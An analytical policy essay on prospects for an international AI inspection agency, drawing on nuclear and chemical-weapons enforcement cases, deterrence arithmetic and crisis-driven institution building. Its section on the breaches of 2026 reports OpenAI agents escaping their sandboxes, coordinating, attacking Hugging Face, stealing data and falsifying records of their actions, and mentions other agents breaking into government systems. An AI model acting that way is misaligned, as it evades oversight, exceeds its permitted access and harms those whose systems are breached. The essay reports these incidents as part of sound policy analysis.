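American AI companies have moved further than their government towards outside oversight of AI. In September 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

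These requests from two leading American companies weaken the argument that safety rules must harm American industry. But they do not amount to support for foreign inspectors, since a company may welcome evaluators it has invited, or a national law that binds its American competitors, and still object to an international official who could see its methods. The two companies also do not represent the whole industry. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary.

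### What would show a change of position

A working channel for reporting AI incidents would be better evidence that either government had changed its mind about inspection than more statements about guardrails, which would show little. The two countries could name the officials who would answer it, set a reporting deadline of perhaps 24 hours, and confirm when they had used it. This would show that they were willing to share bad news, which an agency would also need them to do.

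A stronger sign would be an offer to open a data centre to inspectors. The nuclear precedent is President Lyndon Johnson's announcement in December 1967 that the United States would let the IAEA inspect its civilian nuclear sites, although the NPT would not require it to. He wanted to persuade countries without nuclear weapons that accepting inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The resulting agreement did not take effect until 1980, but the offer immediately showed that the United States was willing to accept inspections voluntarily.

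The United States and China could each name one civilian data centre that trains large AI models. Inspectors from the other country, or from a neutral one, would count the chips and check whether the declared work accounted for the chips' activity. Each government could choose a site with no military customers and withdraw the offer if the other broke its word. Inspecting one site would reveal nothing about hidden training elsewhere, but it would test whether the two governments could protect commercial secrets and maintain inspectors' access during a trade dispute. Neither government is known to have let a rival's inspectors into a frontier data centre.

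Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. If they named two sites and a date for the first visit, that would be far better evidence of a change than anything they announced in Shenzhen.

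## Whether an agency could enforce its findings and keep pace

Even if the United States and China both joined an agency, its inspectors could only report a member they caught training a forbidden model. Somebody else would have to make the member stop. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical weapons have faced this problem several times. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how the IAEA dealt with Iran, and how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dealt with Syria and Russia. All three cases have developed since it was written, and Syria's dispute with the IAEA is a fourth.

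### Iran

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran had a secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors investigated, and in 2006 the agency's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. That time the Council acted, ordering Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposing several rounds of sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The sanctions led to negotiations, and in 2015, 13 years after the programme came to light, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

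The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran still complied at first, according to the IAEA, but began to abandon the limits as American pressure increased.

The Board found Iran non-compliant for a second time in June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board took another 15 months to report the case to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any sanctions. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic and quoted Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calling it "an exercise in futility". The IAEA had followed the same procedure as in 2006, but the permanent members no longer agreed about Iran.

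The bombing also made inspection harder. Iran's envoy argued that an attack so soon after the vote exposed the "hidden agenda" of the countries behind it, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. The timing does not prove that the finding caused the attack, but a government that thinks an inspectors' report may be followed by air strikes has good reason to keep inspectors out. Iran agreed new inspection procedures with the IAEA in September 2025 and cancelled them ten weeks later, according to an IAEA report published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site. Since a new war began in February 2026, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. Iran, Russia and China say full inspections must wait until the attacks and threats end, as Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reported.

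### Syria

In 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Deir ez-Zor in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The agency's board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 and referred it to the Security Council. According to i24NEWS (2026), Bashar al-Assad's government still refused to answer the agency's questions fully.

Assad fell at the end of 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. They found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026). The Board closed the case on 9 September 2026, the same day it voted to report Iran.

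The OPCW's dispute with Syria followed a similar course. Syria joined the organisation in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks, and declared 26 chemical weapons sites. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on one village in 2017. The next year, members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, hold office and stand for election to the Executive Council, SpaceWar reported.

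Syria was the first member whose rights the OPCW had suspended since it began work in 1997, according to Quinn and Masterson (2021) in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. The penalty came four years after the chemical attacks and did Syria little harm. Russia used its veto in the Security Council to block harsher measures. Wasil writes that the OPCW can also remove a member, but Syria Direct explains that its rules do not allow this. Expulsion would probably have been self-defeating, because the inspectors needed Syria to remain bound by the convention.

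The change of government again achieved what the penalty had not. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's voting rights, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The organisation has said that Assad's government may have left 100 sites undeclared.

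### Russia

The closest parallel to a breach by the United States or China is Russia's alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, because Russia also has a veto on the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. According to a comparison of security agreements by Wasil and colleagues, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did not open an official investigation because it considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated".

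The evidence has since improved. In November 2026 the OPCW said that its approved laboratories had found CS, a tear gas banned in warfare, in samples from a trench where Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a gas grenade in September 2024. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reported that 34 countries and the European Union wanted the OPCW to identify those responsible. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that, more than two years after the alleged attack, only Ukraine's own investigation had blamed Russian troops. Russia denies using illegal munitions, and its envoy said that the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated social media post.

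The United States imposed sanctions on Russia, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, though it remains a member of the organisation. It has failed three times in a row to win a seat, most recently for the 2026–2028 term, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. If Ukraine's count of more than 14,000 cases since 2022 is even roughly right, these penalties have not changed Russia's conduct.

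### Other agreements, other breaches

Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements and found trouble with compliance in every one.

| Agreement | What went wrong | How others learned of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Iran ran a secret nuclear programme | An opposition group revealed it in 2002 | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria used poison gas | OPCW investigators reported it | Syria lost its vote |
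| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme | Defectors revealed it from 1989 | The convention had no formal process for inspecting it |
| New START, a US–Russian treaty on nuclear arms | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 | Russia did so openly | The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology | Russia held up changes to the control lists | Other members saw it at meetings | Some adopted controls outside the arrangement |

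Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The Soviet programme supports this conclusion, since it employed more than 50,000 people and stayed hidden for years. But the table also shows that inspectors can do little once a breach is known. Only Iran's breach led to a serious collective penalty, which required the permanent members to agree.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew a similar lesson during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he writes that such an agency would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. He thinks the IAEA largely has the nuclear equivalents of both, and that nobody seriously doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but the country was still being bombed when he wrote.

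He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium enrichment, but whether Iran had decided to build a bomb was much harder to inspect, and the American and Israeli governments disagreed about it. An AI agency might know all about the ten largest data centres and still miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

Brundage supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chip supply chains would be easier to monitor than nuclear ones, but he argues that an agency alone would not be enough. Iran's case supports that argument. It is weaker evidence that inspections fail, because the 2015 nuclear deal was working when the United States left it. Brundage thinks the deal might have prevented the war.

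### How large a penalty would have to be

Some simple arithmetic shows how detection and punishment work together. Suppose a state gains G from a breach that nobody detects. With probability p, inspectors catch it, and it then loses L and gets no gain. On average, the breach is worth (1 − p)G − pL to the state. A state that cares only about this sum will comply only if the sum is negative, which means that:

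L/G > (1 − p)/p

If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching the state (p = 0.5), the penalty must be larger than the gain. At 20% (p = 0.2), it must be more than four times the gain. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance of catching a secret training run.

The formula assumes that a state loses its gain when inspectors catch it. That may be true of uranium, which a state can hand over, but a state that had finished training a forbidden model could surrender one copy of the weights and hide another. It would then keep G even if it were caught, and would comply only if L/G were greater than 1/p.

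| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed if the state loses its gain | Penalty needed if it keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | More than 4G | More than 5G |
| 50 per cent | More than G | More than 2G |
| 95 per cent | More than 0.05G | More than 1.05G |

Good detection can make up for a small penalty in the middle column, but in the last column the penalty would have to exceed the gain even if inspectors were certain to catch the state. An agency would therefore do much better to catch a training run before it finished.

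L must also allow for the chance that nobody imposes the penalty. If sanctions would cost a state 8 billion dollars, but other governments would impose them only one time in four, the state's expected loss is 2 billion. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions against itself, so its chance of facing them from the Council is zero. Its allies are nearly as safe, as Syria was. Better sensors in data centres would raise p, but they would not deter a state that expects no penalty.

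Other penalties need no vote in the Security Council. Governments can stop selling chips to a country, put it on a list like the Financial Action Task Force's, or impose their own sanctions, as the United States did on Russia. But few governments could seriously hurt the United States or China this way.

The United States and China could punish each other more easily. If inspectors caught China training a forbidden model, the United States could resume its own training without anyone's permission, and China would lose the benefit of American restraint. But the threat would hardly deter a government that expected the winner of the AI race to dominate the world, because it would expect an enormous gain from cheating.

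Retaliation of this kind can also end the inspections. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the United States revoked the inspectors' visas, both countries promised to keep to the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons, but each had lost much of its ability to check the other's compliance.

### Penalties that arrive too late

The Board took 454 days to move from its finding against Iran in June 2025 to its vote to report the case. In that time, a company could complete five consecutive 90-day training runs. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three to six each year, the illustrative rates used earlier, other developers could by then match the results of the first run with a quarter to a ninth of the compute.

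Nuclear negotiators use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to build a bomb once it had decided to. Brundage notes that the 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away, which left time to negotiate if inspectors saw it moving closer. He thinks an important change in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, although the most dangerous work might take months. Nobody knows how long it would take. An agency that reported to a quarterly board meeting might be able to respond to a change that took months, but not to one that took hours.

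Writing the rules could take even longer than enforcing them. The IAEA took about 14 years to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections. If AI changes substantially every six to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, it would change between seven and 28 times in that period. A long negotiation may also fail. In 1991 governments asked a group of experts to study ways of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Ten years later the United States rejected the resulting protocol, arguing that a country that cheated could still hide a great deal and that inspections would endanger commercial secrets.

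An AI treaty could avoid some of this delay by leaving out the details that change fastest. The treaty itself would have to say which states must admit inspectors, where the inspectors may go and how members vote. But it could let a board decide:

- the compute threshold
- the safety tests a model must pass
- which types of chip the register covers
- what companies must report, and how soon

The Wassenaar Arrangement already works somewhat like this. Its members revise their lists of controlled goods at a yearly meeting, without a new treaty. But every member has to agree, so Russia could hold up changes, and the others have no procedure for expelling a member that does so.

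The OPCW has a better rule for urgent inspections. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which can start on 12 hours' notice, and the other state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it. An AI agency could apply the same principle to its threshold, for example by lowering it by a factor of three every year unless three-quarters of the board voted to keep it where it was.

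No single member could block such a change to the threshold, but that might deter the members the agency most needs. The United States has more frontier developers than any other country, and it would probably demand a veto over the threshold before joining. Companies also answer to national law, so each country would have to let its regulator adopt the new threshold without waiting for the legislature. Even then, a state could refuse to admit inspectors and accept the consequences.

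### An agency that only informs

Wasil argues that inspectors are useful even when they cannot punish anyone, because governments need facts from a source they trust. The IAEA's record gives his argument considerable support. Its investigation of Iran in the 2000s gave the Security Council a basis for sanctions and the negotiators of the 2015 deal a common set of facts. Inspectors can also clear a state of suspicion. After the United States left the deal, the IAEA could still report that Iran was keeping to it, which Iran could not have established through its own statements.

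Findings can stay useful for years. The IAEA's case against Syria brought no known confession from Assad's government, but it gave his successors a list of questions to answer when they wanted better relations with other countries. Inspectors then confirmed their earlier judgement about the building and placed the uranium under safeguards. Inspectors can no longer find Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but governments know roughly how much is missing because the agency measured it before the war.

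An AI agency could help in the same way with rules that most governments already want their rivals to follow. Brundage points out that hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to produce. He argues that if an agency could show that every large developer was taking basic precautions, none of them would feel forced to abandon caution to keep up.

But information about AI goes out of date much faster. The figure of 440 kilograms is still useful 18 months after inspectors lost sight of the uranium. A count of a country's chips might be useful for almost as long, but an evaluation of its best model could be obsolete by the next release. An AI agency that lost access to a country's developers for 18 months, as the IAEA has lost access to Iran's enrichment sites, would know very little about what those developers could do.

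## Whether a crisis would bring an agency into being

Governments sometimes accept measures after a disaster that they refused before it. The United States and China could start counting the chips in each other's data centres using existing methods. Neither wants to, but a serious enough AI accident might change that.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument at length. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published it on 30 March 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

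### Why a crisis might succeed where planning has failed

Wilkinson and colleagues think that planned cooperation on frontier AI is close to impossible at present, for four reasons. First, the American government has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspectors who would need access to secret model weights and training methods. Second, international institutions lack technical staff and the power to enforce rules. Third, private companies are far richer than the bodies that would oversee them. For example, Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years in 2023, which Chatham House reckons is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Finally, governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, so they cannot agree on how dangerous AI is.

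A crisis could help bring an agency into being by changing what each government stands to lose. In normal times, a treaty has immediate drawbacks, such as slower development and exposed secrets, and it prevents a harm that nobody has yet felt. After a disaster, the harm is obvious, voters expect a response, and officials who would usually object have less time to do so. Governments may then prefer cooperation to doing nothing. The opportunity does not last, because public attention moves on and opponents recover their influence.

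The evidence comes from published research, interviews with crisis experts in 2025 and three case studies. The financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed more than $2 trillion in assets, and governments responded by setting up the Financial Stability Board and tightening capital rules for banks. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost about $8 billion worldwide. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but few international rules followed, because no institution had the authority to make them. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count. Governments competed for vaccines and quarrelled over the origin of the disease, and much of the pandemic agreement they eventually adopted is voluntary.

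From these cases Chatham House's authors draw four conditions under which a crisis is likely to produce lasting rules:

- It harms all the major powers in much the same way.
- Experts can establish what caused it, and people believe them.
- Institutions that can respond already exist.
- A few officials have enough authority to act quickly.

The financial crisis met all four, they argue, and Covid-19 did not.

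Three cases are a small basis for a general rule, and the outcome of each was known before the paper explained it. Calling the harm of 2008 equal is also generous, since China's economy kept growing strongly through 2009. But the paper's conditions were published before the AI breaches of that summer, so the breaches are a fairer test of its argument than the three cases it was based on. Nuclear energy and oil provide other tests.

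### From Hiroshima to Iraq

In June 1946, ten months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium from the mine onwards and run all dangerous nuclear work. It could inspect any country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

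No widely supported proposal for an AI agency goes nearly as far as Baruch's plan for international control of atomic energy. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that the shock of the atomic bomb made leaders take such ideas seriously between about 1944 and 1951. The Soviet Union still rejected the plan. It would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons, and it saw the offer as a way to make American dominance permanent. It wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

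The proposal that succeeded was much less ambitious. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the IAEA came into existence in July 1957. It did not own the world's uranium or prevent the great powers from building bombs, and at first it inspected only the projects that states placed under its safeguards. No single disaster led to its creation. The NPT followed in 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, think the treaty became possible only because each superpower could by then destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

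A near-disaster helped bring about some cooperation in the meantime. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty with Britain banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. The line let the two leaders explain themselves in an emergency without revealing secrets. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 has the same purpose.

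The explosion at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986 produced binding rules faster. Within five months, governments had adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping those affected. Radioactive fallout had crossed much of Europe, so nobody could call the accident a purely Soviet matter, and the IAEA gave the negotiators somewhere to meet. But the conventions gave inspectors no new right to enter a power station.

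IAEA inspectors gained stronger powers only after a member state had deceived them. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go wherever they wanted, and they uncovered a large programme to enrich uranium.

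The IAEA's Board responded in 1992 by confirming that the agency could ask for special inspections of places a state had not declared. In May 1997, six years after the discovery, it approved the model for the Additional Protocol. The scandal thus strengthened an agency that had already existed for more than 30 years. Creating a new agency in the same atmosphere would have been much harder.

### The oil embargo

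Oil-importing countries moved much faster. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands, among others, because those countries supported Israel. By January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Thirteen governments met in Washington in February 1974 and set up a group to plan a common response. In November, 13 months after the embargo began, 16 countries signed the agreement that founded the IEA.

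The embargo on the United States had ended in March, but high oil prices kept the importing countries interested in an agency. They saved time by placing it within the OECD, where most of the necessary officials already worked together. They went ahead without France, which did not want a confrontation with the Arab producers and did not join until 1992.

| Agreement | Who was hurt or threatened | Who had to agree | What states gave up | Time taken |
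|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Countries without the bomb, above all the Soviet Union | The United States and the Soviet Union | Control of all dangerous nuclear work | Never agreed |
| IAEA, 1957 | Both superpowers, by each other's weapons | Both superpowers and dozens of other states | Very little at first | About three and a half years from Eisenhower's speech |
| IEA, 1974 | Most oil importers | 16 industrial countries | Some control over their oil stocks | 13 months |
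| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | The Soviet Union and much of Europe | Each state that joined | The right to keep quiet about accidents that could affect others | Five months |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Countries that had relied on the NPT, especially Iraq's neighbours | The IAEA's Board, then each state for itself | Access to more places and information | Six years |

Governments acted within about a year when they had suffered together and had to give up little. The IEA's founders also didn't need agreement from the countries they feared, which were outside the group. An AI agency would need both the United States and China, which are each other's main worry, so in this respect it resembles the Baruch Plan far more than the IEA.

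Governments also tended to choose remedies that addressed the specific failure. Moscow had been slow to warn its neighbours about Chernobyl, so governments agreed to report accidents. Oil importers had run short, so they agreed to store oil. Of these crises, only Iraq's deception led governments to extend the rights of inspectors. If the pattern holds for AI, an accident would probably lead to safety standards and incident reports, while the discovery of a secret training run would be more likely to lead to an inspecting agency.

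Even then, the precedent is seriously limited because Iraq had just lost a war and could not keep the inspectors out. Nobody could compel the United States or China to admit them in the same way.

### The breaches of 2026

The year's best-known AI accident began as a test of hacking skills. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the closed environments they were running in. They found one another, took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and set up a message board, where they planned the attack on Hugging Face. According to Trager, they stole private information, knew that OpenAI would disapprove and found a way to falsify the records of their actions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. It thought they were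 mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Cases besides those at Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI came to light over the following months. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government website for health insurance statistics. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reported that a review found the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. Trager says that agents from Google and the Chinese company Tencent have also broken into computer systems, and that the victims of such attacks include the American government.

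The UN's scientific panel called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. But nobody appears to have died in any of these incidents, and no country lost its electricity, hospitals or banks.

Governments and the UN then did a great deal in a short time:

- Norway and Finland published their appeal on 21 September, and the UN panel released a brief on the loss of human control the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).
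- At the UN General Assembly that month, leaders put forward several different plans. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists a UN convention (Turkey), a framework convention (Singapore), global principles (Britain), compulsory testing and incident reports (Germany and Singapore) and an agreement on autonomous weapons (Austria).
- The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported.
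- The United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel, and American companies signed the White House accord.
- In November came the Paris Declaration and the Bridgetown appeal.
- The General Assembly arranged an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, to build support for the UN dialogue in May 2027.

Governments had planned two of 2026's international AI meetings before the attack, so neither was a response to it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the G7 summit with AI executives in France and the first UN dialogue in Geneva, which opened several days before the agents escaped.

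Warnings mattered as well as damage. In September, shortly before the appeal, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who was already discussing the subject with leaders abroad, said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). His reaction weakens the claim that governments act only after a disaster, although the governments that acted first mostly had no frontier developers to restrain.

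By early December, nearly five months after the attack, no government had published the text of a treaty to create an agency, and none had agreed to admit international inspectors.

### Whether the harm was too small

The 2026 breaches only partly met the conditions set by Wilkinson and colleagues. American companies suffered most of the known harm, but Chinese developers have had similar accidents, so both governments have had a warning from their own industry. Investigators established the main events at Hugging Face within about six weeks, but experts still disagree about what they mean. The UN panel considers them a step towards losing control of AI, while Yann LeCun considers them a result of bad engineering. An existing network of testing institutes could advise, but it had no authority over the companies. The US government could act quickly within its own borders, but nobody had comparable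 authority internationally.

The Hugging Face attack also did much less damage than earlier crises that changed little. WannaCry locked files at more than a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service, yet it led to hardly any international rules. Anyone who had accepted the conditions in March 2026 would therefore have expected the attack to lead to more meetings and declarations, but not to an agency.

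That supports the argument only weakly, because almost any theory of how governments behave would predict that an accident with so few victims would not persuade two rivals to open their data centres. The argument is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that a crisis was too small, that it harmed the two countries too unequally, or that its cause was too unclear. Covid-19 shows that size alone is not enough. A disaster that harmed both countries badly, had an undisputed cause and still led to nothing within two or three years would be strong evidence against the argument.

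It is too early to judge whether the events of 2026 will lead to an agency. The IEA did not exist five months into the oil crisis either, but a group of governments led by the United States was already drafting plans for it. No comparable group is drafting plans for an AI agency.

The kind of crisis would matter as much as its size. Suppose an escaped AI agent stopped card payments in the United States and China for three days, and both governments could tell from computer records that the same fault was responsible. They might well agree on new rules within months, because they would have suffered the same harm from a known cause and their central banks already work together. But the rules would probably cover how banks use AI and be agreed through the Financial Stability Board. The two governments would not necessarily create an agency to inspect AI laboratories.

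A crisis far worse than the loss of card payments could leave the American and Chinese governments less willing to admit each other's inspectors. If an American company's agent cut off the electricity in Shanghai, China might take this for an attack. American assurances would do little to persuade it otherwise, especially if the agent had altered its own records, as OpenAI's did. If a terrorist group used a Chinese open-weight model to help make a biological weapon, the United States would probably blame China for allowing the model's release.

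### How likely an agency is

Most published judgements about an agency's prospects give no numerical probabilities. Lenta.ru reported that in October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the Russian analyst Kozyulin still called a counterpart to the IAEA unlikely. Trager is similarly doubtful about a binding treaty for now. Wilkinson and colleagues do not estimate how likely a crisis is, or how likely it would be to lead to an agreement.

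Their argument depends on both numbers. Let c be the chance of a severe AI crisis by some date, a the chance that such a crisis leads to an inspecting agency that both the United States and China join, and b the chance that they create one without a crisis. Then the chance of an agency is:

c × a + (1 − c) × b

Someone might put the chance of a severe crisis by 2030 at 30 per cent, the chance that it produces an agency at 20 per cent, and the chance of an agency without a crisis at 1 per cent. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 7 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that a person can believe a crisis is by far the most likely route to an agency and still think an agency improbable. If better preparation raised the chance that a crisis led to an agency to 40 per cent, the total would rise to about 13 per cent.

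### The danger of waiting

One obvious objection to relying on a crisis is that a disaster serious enough to change policy in both Washington and Beijing might kill a great many people and be impossible to reverse. Governments could recapitalise banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but they cannot recall a model once its weights have spread. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no later chance to found an agency. Even the shock of the atomic bombings in 1945 came too late to prevent a nuclear arms race.

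Wilkinson and colleagues accept much of this. They write that crises are not desirable, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best" to an agreement reached in advance. They advise preparing for a crisis while continuing to work for agreement. Governments might use the argument as an excuse for delay, since a minister who believes that nothing can happen before a disaster has little reason to work on a treaty now.

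A government that improvises can also do unnecessary damage. In June 2026, after a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rasser (2026) recalls in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that they stayed off for 18 days. The episode showed that a government can stop a model without an international agency, but that it may do so crudely if it is unprepared.

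The most useful preparation for an agency would be a draft treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. The United States had prepared a full draft years earlier, so negotiators could move quickly once enough countries were willing. An AI draft would settle the main duties, the wording and the method of checking compliance. It would be divided into parts so that governments could adopt whichever ones suited the crisis. Governments would leave the hardest questions, such as how much sovereignty to give up, until they were ready to sign. An inspecting agency depends on the answers to those questions, so a finished draft could still fail as Baruch's plan did.

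Other preparations would help governments to understand a crisis and contain it:

- AI safety institutes would receive formal duties in an emergency and the money to carry them out, and allied institutes would form joint teams of experts.
- National laws would define in advance which events trigger emergency powers, with courts and parliaments able to prevent abuse.
- Developers would build in ways to shut models down, and would agree beforehand how to share information with governments and with one another.
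- Governments would set up private diplomatic channels and practise together with simulated crises.
- Investigators from several countries would learn to trace the cause of an incident jointly, so that one government's account did not have to convince all the others.

Joint investigation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because disputes over the cause of the pandemic did so much harm. It would also get officials from rival countries used to examining the same evidence, as inspectors would later have to do. But under the proposal, the investigating teams would probably begin among allies, and China would have little reason to trust a finding by American and British experts about an American company's AI agent.

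Some of this work could start without a change in relations between the major powers. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) finds that cooperation is most feasible on incident reporting, a shared vocabulary for risks, and training for countries with few experts, because none of these requires anyone to reveal sensitive details or grant access to computing power. They are of limited value to an inspecting agency for the same reason, since it would need that access.

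To be ready for inspections as well, governments would need tested equipment, trained inspectors and a few data centres where they had already tried out the procedures. The small trials by Amodo and Lucid Computing are a beginning. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA took six years to produce new inspection rules, even though it already had experienced inspectors. An AI agency would start without staff or rules, and political interest in creating it might last only a few months.
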